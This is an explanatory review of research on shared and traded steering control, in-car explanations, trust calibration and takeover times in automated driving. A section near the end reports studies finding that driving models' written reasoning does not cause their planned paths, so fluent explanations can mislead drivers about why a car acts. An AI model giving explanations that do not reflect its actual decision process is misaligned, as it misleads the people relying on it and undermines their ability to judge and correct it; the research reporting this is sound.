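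The type of failure also favours shared control. The system turned the wheel towards the motorcycle, so drivers could feel the mistake as it began. In the Jiangxi crash and the Volvo test-track experiments, the car failed to respond to something in its path, and a driver would have felt nothing unusual. The drivers in this study also had little chance to become complacent, because the system failed in every drive, while most real drivers go for months without a failure.

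### Feeling understood by a fixed path

After each automated drive, people rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including one that the car had understood their intentions. They rated that statement lower when there had been more torque conflict (coefficient −0.34, p = 0.001). George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, and confirmed only this one. It remains statistically significant after correction for 15 tests.

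In fact, the system followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, and nothing the driver did could change that path. When people felt understood, the recorded path and the forces on the wheel happened to suit them. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a sense of mutual understanding by tuning the steering carefully, without any software that adapts to the driver.

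This is convenient for designers but risky for drivers. Someone who feels that the car knows what they want might also expect it to know when they want to pull in, or to have noticed the same motorcyclist they have. The experiment didn't test whether people draw such conclusions, but it shows that they can have this feeling even when the car isn't inferring what they want.

The association also doesn't show that torque conflict made people feel misunderstood. Drivers who already think the car has misunderstood them may push harder, or a badly timed return to the lane could cause both the pushing and the poor rating. To find out, researchers would have to keep the car's path the same and vary only the force on the wheel.

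Torque conflict may not be entirely bad. Under shared control, drivers tended to have a stronger sense of sufficient control on drives with more conflict (0.39, p = 0.01). George and colleagues found this in an exploratory search without correcting for the number of comparisons, so it could be chance. It is plausible, though, because drivers may feel in charge when they push against the wheel and the car goes where they want.

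Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure also felt more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. Complacency is an obvious explanation, but they doubt it because drivers using shared control both reacted faster and rated their control higher. However, their analysis already accounts for the difference between the two kinds of steering, so complacency could still explain differences between drives with the same kind of steering.

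Drivers gave higher ratings for trust, safety, working together and understanding the car with shared control. They did not feel significantly better understood by the car, and they felt about equally responsible in both conditions. These comparisons were also exploratory, and each used a single question.

George and colleagues did not report a link between torque conflict and trust either. Trust was higher on drives where the car strayed further from the system's path and spent longer in the opposite lane. Perhaps people trusted the car more when it let them choose their own path, although George and colleagues warn that this may apply only to their overtaking scenario. Feeling understood and trusting the car may therefore depend on different things, which is a problem for the claim that a car gains trust by doing what its driver wants.

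In written answers at the end, one participant felt misunderstood because the car had returned to its lane too early and could have caused a crash. Two said that when either kind of steering pushed against their intention, the car seemed to be taking control away rather than sharing it. Four complained of having to readjust after abrupt takeovers. Light resistance and gentle corrections made the car seem cooperative. One person felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel forced them into certain moves, and another felt less responsible under traded control because they weren't steering.

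These answers help interpret the ratings, but many points come from only one or two people. Two researchers sorted the answers, agreeing at first on 38 of 57 factors and settling the rest by discussion. George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both kinds of steering, without alerts, takeover requests or a path that adapted to the driver. A better version of either kind could change the comparison.

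### Whether to share or to trade

Researchers at Delft have argued about this choice for years. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) traced persistent trouble with automation to a lack of mutual understanding between people and machines. Classroom debates over the next decade led to a written debate, *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), in which Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer judges.

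Abbink argues that traded control is the best solution once carmakers accept responsibility for what the automation does, but that drivers should stay physically involved as long as they are responsible. People who only supervise lose track of the road and rely on the system too much, whereas a driver with their hands on a live wheel can feel the system's limits and correct its mistakes with the fast reflexes people use in walking and cycling. The system might also learn from these corrections and adjust its path.

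His best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which a simulated sensor failure returned the car to manual steering just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, and all of those with traded control drove off it. De Winter replies that such cases must be rare, because this one combines a complete failure, the worst possible moment and drivers who did not know the system's limits. That is a fair estimate of the risk, but the experiment still shows what happens when people who are not steering suddenly have to, and drivers of partial automation (Level 2) cars have to be ready to take over in this way.

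De Winter also finds the everyday benefits small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with the guidance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. A car at the higher speed has about 15% more energy to lose in a crash, which outweighs the benefit of being 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre. Designers could prevent this increase in speed by weakening the guidance above a certain speed, which worked when the researchers tried it.

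The same principle applies to speed. Abbink's laboratory developed an accelerator pedal that converts the signals used by adaptive cruise control into force against the driver's foot. Abbink says the pedal reduces effort, increases the distance to the car ahead and helps drivers respond faster when the automation fails. De Winter cites an experiment in which drivers with haptic guidance kept a slightly less steady gap than those without it, and notes that drivers in an older study found the counterforce uncomfortable.

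The effects of long use are a harder problem. Research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance doesn't help people learn them and may get in the way. A driver who has come to depend on the wheel's push might therefore steer worse in a car without it, or when the guidance suddenly stops. De Winter thinks this could be worse than the loss of skill under traded control, because the driver keeps switching between two kinds of steering feel. But a driver who never steers presumably loses skill too, and there is no long-term evidence for either side.

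De Winter's strongest numbers come from emergencies. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an automatic system steered around a pedestrian, either alone, with the steering wheel disconnected, or by guiding the driver's hands. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the system chose correctly 99% of the time:

| Who steers in the emergency | Collisions per 1,000 |
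|---|---|
| System alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak haptic guidance | 228 |

Abbink would leave such systems out of the debate because automatic emergency braking acts only at the last moment, when a person could no longer respond, so drivers don't come to rely on it for ordinary driving. De Winter calls this moving the goalposts. But a car can share the steering with its driver for a whole journey and still take over for one second to avoid a pedestrian. The table is therefore a good argument for automatic emergency steering, but little evidence about who should steer the rest of the time.

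Petermeijer sides with neither. He finds Abbink's claim that shared control keeps drivers engaged plausible but sees little evidence for it, since a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. In the Volvo experiments, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not visibly reduce crashes. This supports his doubt, although the car was steering for the drivers rather than sharing control with them.

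He also reports one of the few direct comparisons of traded and shared control outside a simulator. On a test track, the same software steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one in both modes. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the system off, while with shared control they corrected the car's line and felt the wheel resist. Both would probably annoy people in daily use, but drivers in this test preferred shared control.

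Petermeijer proposes choosing the type of control according to the surroundings. Traded control suits simple roads, where the system rarely fails and can give plenty of warning before it does. Shared control suits moderately complex roads, where mistakes come without warning. In a crowded city centre, manual driving may have to replace even shared control. De Winter and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and carmakers haven't followed it closely. Several now sell hands-free partial automation for motorways, which leaves the driver responsible but feeling nothing through the wheel. Under Abbink's rule, these cars shouldn't use traded control, while under Petermeijer's that depends on how much warning they give.

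### Cooperative controls in cars on sale

In products, the alternative is often to keep the system on when the driver intervenes, as in the iX3. BMW Group calls its version Symbiotic Drive and says the iX3 is the first car in the world with brakes that work this way.

According to BMW's British website, if a driver has set a speed and brakes gently, the car slows down and then accelerates back to the previous speed. With many older systems, touching the brake cancels the set speed and the driver has to restore it. BMW's design saves that step, which is useful in town, where drivers often slow down briefly to let someone out of a side street.

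It also involves a guess about what the driver wants. The car treats a gentle press on the brake as a temporary need to slow down, not as a new preference for a lower speed. That works for the side street. But if a driver brakes gently because the road has become wet, the car will speed up again, and the driver must brake harder or lower the set speed. Drivers will probably learn this quickly because the car responds the same way every time, but the first time could be unpleasant.

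BMW describes what its system does but not the forces involved, so it isn't clear how closely the steering resembles the spring in the example. The steering supplier JTEKT is more explicit. *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving*, by Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, describes the company's electric power steering, which lets the driver steer over the automation without deactivating it. The driver only has to hold, turn and release the wheel, and can feel where the automation is heading while turning it.

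Testers have rewarded cooperative designs since at least 2020. That year, Euro NCAP assessed the driver assistance in ten cars and rated Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi "very good", according to the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond (2020). Tesla got only a moderate overall result, although its system gave high-quality assistance and intervened well in emergencies. Euro NCAP objected that driver and car cooperated too little. The system seemed to offer either full automation or full manual control, and Autopilot switched itself off when a driver steered around an object in the road.

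That verdict applies to the 2020 system, but Autopilot still worked this way when Mueller and colleagues surveyed American owners in 2023 and 2024. An all-or-nothing design has the merit that the driver never has to push against the car for long, but it is a poor match for what most of those owners expected.

### A steering wheel with air chambers

Torque on the steering wheel both steers the car and gives the driver information. The system therefore can't signal a turn in advance by turning the wheel, because that would start the turn. The University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute have developed a steering wheel that separates the two functions, according to Pravda.ru's *Pneumatic steering wheel uses air pressure to negotiate control with autonomous systems*.

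The steering wheel's rim has air chambers at the ten o'clock and two o'clock positions, where drivers often hold it. Before the system turns left, it inflates the left chamber, and the driver feels the rim swell under the left hand. A driver who objects can squeeze the air out of the chamber without steering against the car or switching the system off. The system can then respond with a series of pulses to signal that it still rates the turn as necessary.

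The idea builds on *Communication is a Two-Way Street* (Baez, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), which tested a shape-changing steering wheel with 30 people. The wheel's changing grip supplemented haptic shared control, so drivers could still feel the steering forces.

In simulator trials with sudden obstacles and complicated turns, drivers using the air-chamber wheel spent less time fighting the system, braked hard less often, and reported less strain and frustration. Their trust also recovered faster after the system made an error. Pravda.ru gives no figures, so the size of these benefits is unknown.

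The quicker recovery of trust is the most interesting result, but it may not be entirely good. A driver who has felt the car signal a turn and has been able to refuse it may regard an error as a misunderstanding that can be corrected. But if a sensor fault caused the error, lower trust would be the right response. A chamber inflating on the left shows that the system is about to steer left, but not whether it has detected a motorcyclist there. The researchers noted that people might come to trust the system too much because its signals feel so natural.

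## How a car shows what it is about to do

The air-chamber steering wheel lets drivers feel in their hands that a turn is coming. A car can also show what it is about to do through its motion, a line on a display, a sound, a spoken message or a vibration. These signals matter most with partial automation (Level 2), where the driver needs time to stop a bad manoeuvre.

### Movements that reveal a goal

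A lane change can be perfectly normal and still surprise a driver who did not know it was coming. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, describe this difference with two terms. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. Both are conditional probabilities, but they run in opposite directions:

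predictability: P(motion | goal)

legibility: P(goal | motion so far)

The vertical bar means "given". Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect a machine to act efficiently, so more efficient movements are more probable. Bayes' rule then turns the first probability into the second.

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is behind a slow lorry, and the driver thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the car will move left. The driver then watches the car for two seconds.

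| Movement in the first two seconds | Probability if the car is changing lanes | Probability if it is staying | Probability of a lane change, given this movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the middle | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Moves 20 cm left | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Moves 60 cm left | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

A smooth lane change starts gently, so the most predictable way to begin one is to stay near the middle of the lane. But a car staying behind the lorry would do the same. The 60-centimetre move is the most legible because a car staying in its lane would hardly ever make it, although it is also an unusual way to begin a lane change.

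Exaggerating a movement too much can make its meaning less clear. Suppose the driver also allows a 2% chance that the lane centring is failing, which would always produce a 60-centimetre drift. The probability that this movement means a lane change then falls from 0.71 to 0.42, and a fault is just as likely. In experiments with people new to robots, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that moderate exaggeration made a robot's goal easier to read, but beyond a certain point the motion became confusing and people were less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

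Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people and a robot worked together on a physical task, and raised people's ratings of qualities such as trust and comfort. The same definitions apply to driving, but the benefits may not carry over, because a car's movements affect the traffic around it. A robot arm can take a detour to make its goal clear without bothering anyone, while a car that moves to the edge of its lane takes space from the vehicle beside it.

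Cars also have indicators, which most robots lack, so a car can reveal its goal early and still change lanes in the usual smooth way. Legible motion matters more for manoeuvres that have no standard signal, such as giving way. A car that begins to brake gently well before a crossing shows that it will probably stop. If it brakes late and hard, the driver can't tell until the last moment whether it will.

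### Five channels

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Channel | What it can convey | How quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own motion | Direction or change of speed | Only once the car has begun to move | No reason, and easy to mistake for a fault |
| Path drawn on the road view | Where the car plans to go | At a glance, a few seconds ahead | The driver has to be looking |
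| Short sound | That something is happening | Well under a second | The driver must have learned what it means |
| Speech | The action and the reason | One to three seconds | Often too slow in an emergency |
| Vibration | Urgency, and perhaps a side | Well under a second | No reason, and needs contact with the seat or wheel |

The quickest signals, such as a vibration in the seat, carry the least information. A buzz on the left of the seat might mean that the car is about to move left or that there is a motorcycle on the left, and these could call for opposite responses. Speech can remove the ambiguity, but it takes longer and some drivers can't hear it. Researchers are therefore studying other channels, as in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026).

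### What the car is doing and why

A spoken message can describe the car's action, the reason for it, or both. In *Why did my car just do that*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested these options on 64 university students, who drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The car braked by itself if a collision was imminent, for example when someone stepped into the road. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard "Car is braking", a quarter "Obstacle ahead", and a quarter "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", while the rest heard nothing.

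Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times. Those who heard both the action and the reason averaged 1.06 times. For students who were not told what the car was doing, hearing the reason made no difference.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" leads drivers to think the car is in charge, so they become passive even about the steering, which was still their job. This is plausible, but only one of the six safety measures, road-edge excursions, showed a significant effect, so the finding needs repeating.

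Students accepted the system more when they heard a reason for the braking. Their ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it was came to 24.3 with a reason and 21.4 without one, apparently out of 40. The braking was the same for everyone, so the difference came from the words.

Koo and colleagues report that the combined message went with the best driving but made people feel worst. They blame information overload and warn designers that drivers may not like the safest option best. The published figures are confusing, because higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, yet the combined message scored higher (15.57) than the messages without the action (11.75). The conclusion makes sense only if higher scores actually mean that people felt more anxious, annoyed and frustrated.

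Timing could also explain the bad feelings. At three words a second, the combined message takes more than two seconds, so the car started braking before the voice reached the word "obstacle". "Obstacle ahead" would have ended before the braking started. A shorter or earlier combined message might have caused less anxiety.

### Before or after the act

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of a car's explanations. In a University of Michigan simulator, 32 people each took four drives in a car that drove itself and never needed them to take over. Each drive included three unexpected events, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road. The car gave no explanation on one drive, explained its actions seven seconds before taking them on another, and explained them within a second afterward on a third. On the remaining drive, it described the situation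 and asked for permission to act, for example with "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?"

Only the advance explanation raised trust, with ratings significantly higher than for no explanation, a late explanation or a request for permission. When the advance and late explanations were taken together, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.482). Timing had no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload.

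Du and colleagues think timing may be why earlier studies disagreed. In the studies that found benefits, the car explained itself before it acted. In a study by Körber and colleagues, the explanation came after a takeover request, and drivers' understanding improved but their trust did not increase significantly.

The events differed between drives, which weakens the comparison. On the drive with late explanations, one event was a truck that had stopped abruptly, which may be more alarming than traffic reported ahead on the route. The events themselves may therefore explain some of the difference in trust.

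People thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent than the one that announced its plan (p = 0.041), but they ranked the two drives about equally high for trust, above those with the silent car and the car that explained itself late. These results are relevant to whether a car should ask when it is unsure what the driver wants, though the participants were effectively passengers. A driver who is responsible for a lane change may find a veto more useful.

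Seven seconds is also a long time on a motorway. At 110 km/h, the car would have to plan its actions more than 200 metres in advance. It can often do this for an exit or a slow lorry, but not for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. For sudden events, the car can realistically give only a very short message at the time or a message afterwards.

One compromise is to give the essentials first and the reason on request. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 people in a simulator with conditional automation (Level 3). Drivers found a voice assistant more natural, and thought it responded faster, when it waited for them to ask for the reason than when it delivered everything at once. This works only if the driver has time to ask.

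No single rule on timing is likely to suit every drive. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper about when an in-car assistant should speak, cites earlier findings that perceived risk, cultural context, the difficulty of the driving and whether the explanation is correct all affect how people react. Their reactions also depend on what else they are doing at the time.

### Voice and text

A driver can listen to a car's voice while watching the road but has to look away to read text, unless it appears in the line of sight. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared voice and text in a virtual reality study of 36 people. The simulated car was fully automated (Level 5), though people could press one button to make it more cautious and another to overrule it.

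Everyone took a first drive without buttons or explanations, a second with buttons only, and a third with both. On the last drive, half the participants heard messages such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", and the other half read them at the top of their view.

Trust was 0.25 points higher with voice than with text on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.469). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.88, so voice could still have a useful advantage, or text a small one. People with voice also pressed the buttons about once more on average, but this difference was not significant either. Trust was more closely related to how comfortable people already were with automation (a correlation of 0.48).

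Thirty-two of the 36 people found the drive with buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. The explanations may not be the only reason, because it was also the last drive, when people knew the car and the buttons best. On the drive before it, Avgousti had told them to try the buttons often, and pressing them too much could cause a minor collision. Twelve people preferred the first drive, which had no buttons, to that drive.

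The comparison is weak evidence about Level 2 because these participants did not have to supervise the road. Reading was less of a drawback for them than it would be for a driver who might need to brake.

### Showing what the car has detected

A display of the car's plan shows where the car is going, but the driver may also want to know whether it has detected a cyclist ahead. Some displays therefore mark the objects the system has recognised. Honda's experimental display did something similar, turning a lorry red once the driver had pointed it out.

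Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested both kinds of information in a Level 2 simulator. They had 48 drivers, all of whom owned or knew cars with driving automation. Augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the view of the road, showed one of the following:

- **Perception only:** coloured boxes with labels around detected objects, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs.
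- **Plan only:** a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance.
- **Both** the boxes and the line.
- **Neither.**

Each driver went through six silent failures, in which the system missed a hazard. The displays still contained clues. A pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run straight through them.

The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path raised trust the most. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. The ranking of the displays is uncertain because only 12 drivers used each one, half of them driving at night.

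The display that raised trust most was not the one that most improved awareness. This is still a little worrying, because these drivers had just seen the system miss hazards and had good reason to trust it less. But they may reasonably have been more willing to use the system because the display let them see a bad plan in time. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask separately about trust in the driving and trust in the display.

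Boxes also require the driver to notice when one is missing, a weakness that better graphics won't fix. On a busy street with twenty boxes, a twenty-first object without one may not stand out. In half of the failures, the hazard was hidden at first, for example a pedestrian behind an advertising board. No camera could detect the pedestrian yet, so the missing box is not a sign of failure. The driver has to recognise the board as a reason to slow down, and a display full of correct boxes might make that less likely.

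### Raising trust or calibrating it

A display can also show how certain the system is, for instance with a gauge that drops in fog. Findings on such displays seem to conflict. Du and colleagues cite two 2013 studies, one by Beller and colleagues and one by Helldin and colleagues, which found that uncertainty information increased trust and acceptance and gave drivers a better idea of the system's limits. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Stowers and colleagues in which such information could lower trust.

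Both effects could be good. Calibrated trust should rise where the system works well and fall where it doesn't, so the average can go either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles 99% of situations in clear weather and 70% in fog, and that a driver spends equal time in each. Treating trust as the share of situations that the driver expects the car to handle gives a simple comparison:

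| Display | Trust in clear weather | Trust in fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Planned path only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty gauge | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The gauge gives the lowest average trust but by far the best calibration, so a study that reported only average trust would rank it last. Few of the experiments on explanations can show whether the explanations calibrated trust, because the car drove equally well whatever people heard. In such a design, higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the car too little to begin with.

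In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) set out to calibrate drivers' trust with a model that decides when to switch augmented-reality cues on or off. They built the model from data on people in a city driving simulator. The car can't observe trust or mental workload, so the model treats each as a hidden state that is either low or high. It estimates trust from whether the driver leaves the driving to the system, and workload from where the driver looks. It then predicts how the cues are likely to change both, given the system's reliability, the traffic and whether there are pedestrians at the junction.

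More information on the display adds to the driver's workload, and a driver who is busy reading it may brake late. Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their boxes for this reason.

If cues raise trust, a car with this approach may hide them when it estimates that its driver trusts it too much, depriving the person responsible for the driving of information. The estimate could also be wrong. Akash and colleagues assume that only workload affects gaze, although they cite evidence that trust affects it too. A driver who watches the road closely out of distrust could therefore look overloaded and lose the display just when they want it.

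### Reliability against reasoning

If displays mainly help people judge a machine, its track record might work as well. In a U.S. Army study, people watched a simulated squad of soldiers and a small robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread events. The robot always showed what it was doing, why, and what outcome it expected. In some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

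*When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 2019) reports that people's trust in a robot depended largely on its reliability, whether or not they saw its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised trust only while the robot was collecting or filtering information. After one error, people continued to rate the robot as less reliable even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings slowly recovered, but they remained less sure of their own judgement than people who had never seen an error.

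*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) also reports that neither the agent's reliability nor its transparency affected people's workload, their awareness of the situation or how well they spotted targets.

This is good evidence that explanations don't make up for mistakes. It is weaker evidence against giving explanations at all, because even the less transparent robot gave some reasons for its actions. The observers also couldn't use what they learned to prevent an error, whereas a driver who sees that the planned path runs through a pedestrian can brake. A display may therefore be useful even if it doesn't increase trust.

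Taylor and colleagues found that reliability mattered in driving too, although they varied the accuracy of the voice assistant's information. The assistant was always right for half of the drivers and right 67% of the time for the others. Drivers with the accurate assistant took over faster when the car asked them to, regardless of how the assistant delivered its explanations.

False explanations can damage trust even in a car that drives well. In *What Did My Car Say* (2024), a simulated driving study with 232 people, errors in the explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less inclined to let it drive. The effect was stronger when the errors were larger or could have caused more harm. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which reports on the same four outcomes and probably the same experiment, notes that the car drove equally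 well throughout, but people still lost confidence in its driving.

That reaction is sensible if a wrong explanation means the car has misread the road, but mistaken if one part of the software drives and another produces the explanations.

### Explanations that do not steer the car

Some newer driving models take in camera images and produce both a written explanation and a planned path. Such a model may have learned to write a suitable explanation without using it to choose the path. A passenger who reads "Slowing for the pedestrian" would naturally assume that the car slowed because of the pedestrian and would do so again, but that could be wrong.

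*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning causes its plan, using models trained on driving questions with written reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed the models' planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own state and navigation route caused large drops. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

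*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand which objects matter. At a junction, for example, a green light is the reason the car can go. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and a car parked at the roadside is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about recorded scenes, including some about what would have happened if something had been different, and 1,000 reference paths for such altered scenes.

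The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Adapting a general model to driving lowered its score on the questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. Models that answered well were no more likely to plan well. When told that the scene had changed, most either overreacted or kept nearly the same path.

The reference paths are reconstructions, since nobody can record what a car would have done if the light hadn't been red. A language model drafted the descriptions of which objects mattered, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. These problems make the exact scores uncertain, but they don't explain why the earlier paper found the same gap between words and plans by a different method.

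A fluent explanation can mislead people about how well a car drives. If a good driving system and a poor one would both produce "Slowing for the pedestrian" nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule the sentence should not change anyone's opinion of the driving. Yet in a study by Koo and colleagues, students rated the same automatic braking more highly when they heard a reason for it. A carmaker could therefore raise trust by improving the language model without improving the driving.

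A line drawn directly from the planning software is harder to get wrong in this way, because it shows the path the car will take unless the plan changes. The line gives no reason, but the driver can check it against the road within seconds. Developers can check a written reason by removing the pedestrian from the camera images. If the car still slows down just as much, the pedestrian was not the reason.

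## Handing control over and taking it back

A display of the car's plan helps only a driver who is looking at it. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be watching a film when the car reaches roadworks or a tunnel that it can't handle. The car issues a takeover request and must keep driving until the driver has control. With partial automation (Level 2), the driver must step in even if the car gives no warning.

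### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h towards roadworks that close its lane, and the driver is reading on a phone.

| Step | What the driver does | What the car can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hears a chime or feels a vibration | When it gave the signal |
| Eyes to the road | Looks up from the phone | Gaze, through a camera |
| Hands to the wheel | Puts the phone down and takes hold | Touch on the wheel |
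| Understanding | Works out that the lane is closed and a van is alongside | Very little |
| First input | Steers or brakes | Wheel angle and pedal position |
| Stable control | Holds a steady line at a suitable speed | Smoothness of the driving over many seconds |

The steps overlap in practice. A driver may grab the wheel while still looking for the cones, and may still be working out what the traffic is doing long after starting to steer.

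Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first input. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, an input commonly counts once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel.

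How quickly a driver takes back control is easy to record but a poor sign of readiness. Liang and colleagues cite research in which the time people took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They try to exclude the reflex by counting only the first conscious input, but a driver who snatches at the wheel can also turn it by the 2 degrees that count as conscious.

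A driver's attention takes longer to recover. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite earlier research which found that drivers can need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving. A quick first input can be a bad sign. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, point to studies in which people under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

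### How long a takeover takes

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they didn't need to hurry.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes people faster or slower:

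| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

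The figures for traffic, anticipation and the type of signal are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies. A newer review, *Automated vehicles human machine interfaces design* (2026), supports the last row. It found that vibration and other touch signals generally work better than visual ones, and that combining signals can work better still.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating drivers' ability to respond from their motivation to respond quickly. A driver with time to spare will first check the mirrors and shift into a better sitting position, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. The same distinction may explain why age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Older people have slower reactions, but they may choose to take over promptly even when they don't have to.

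Handheld devices delay takeovers mostly because drivers have to move their arms back to the wheel. In related work by the same group, this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the takeover signal. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen as a safer option.

Eriksson and Stanton studied non-emergency takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove at 70 mph in a simulator and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. People doing a second task took longer, and their times varied more.

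The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should plan for the range of takeover times, not only the average. Suppose ten drivers need 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 4, 6 and 12 seconds. The average is about 4 seconds, but even if the car gave everyone 7 seconds, one driver in ten would be too late. However, the person who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to hurry and might have been much faster in an emergency.

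The averages have two further weaknesses. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so the averages leave out the worst cases. Also, only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of just 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had reported. But those drivers may have been watching the road all along. If so, their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone who is reading would take over.

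### How the car can forecast the driver

A car that plans to hand over control has to predict how long its driver will need. Liang and colleagues propose a simple formula for the time it should allow:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after the first input. In the experiments Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the time budgets researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The buffer is the larger part of the budget, but researchers have studied it less.

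The statistical model in the 2019 meta-analysis gives a rough predicted takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is watching something hands-free, hears an urgent request and has no other traffic to deal with. Holding a device multiplies this by about 1.26, and nearby traffic by about 1.20. A driver holding a phone in traffic would need about 3.25 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20). With a 6-second buffer, the car would have to issue its request 9.25 seconds ahead, which is about 280 metres at 110 km/h.

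Many experiments instead give every driver 7 seconds, or about 210 metres at that speed. Liang and colleagues cite findings that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with this much time, and that it may be too short for most people in real takeovers. But if the request comes much earlier, a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

The forecast can be only as good as the car's data about its driver. Liang and colleagues consider hand and foot position, the surrounding traffic and the automation's records to be well-tested predictors, and heart rate a promising but unreliable one. They treat gaze as ready for use in their text but list it as still emerging in their comparison of sensors. Other work, such as *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025),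 considers the driver's spare mental capacity.

Even a perfect forecast is useless if the car detects the roadworks too late, so Zhang and colleagues prefer longer-range sensors, or cars that warn each other by radio, to new kinds of alert.

### How the driver can forecast the car

Drivers also have to predict what the car will do. In the meta-analysis, they took back control about half a second faster when they could anticipate the car's request, for example from the weather or the traffic.

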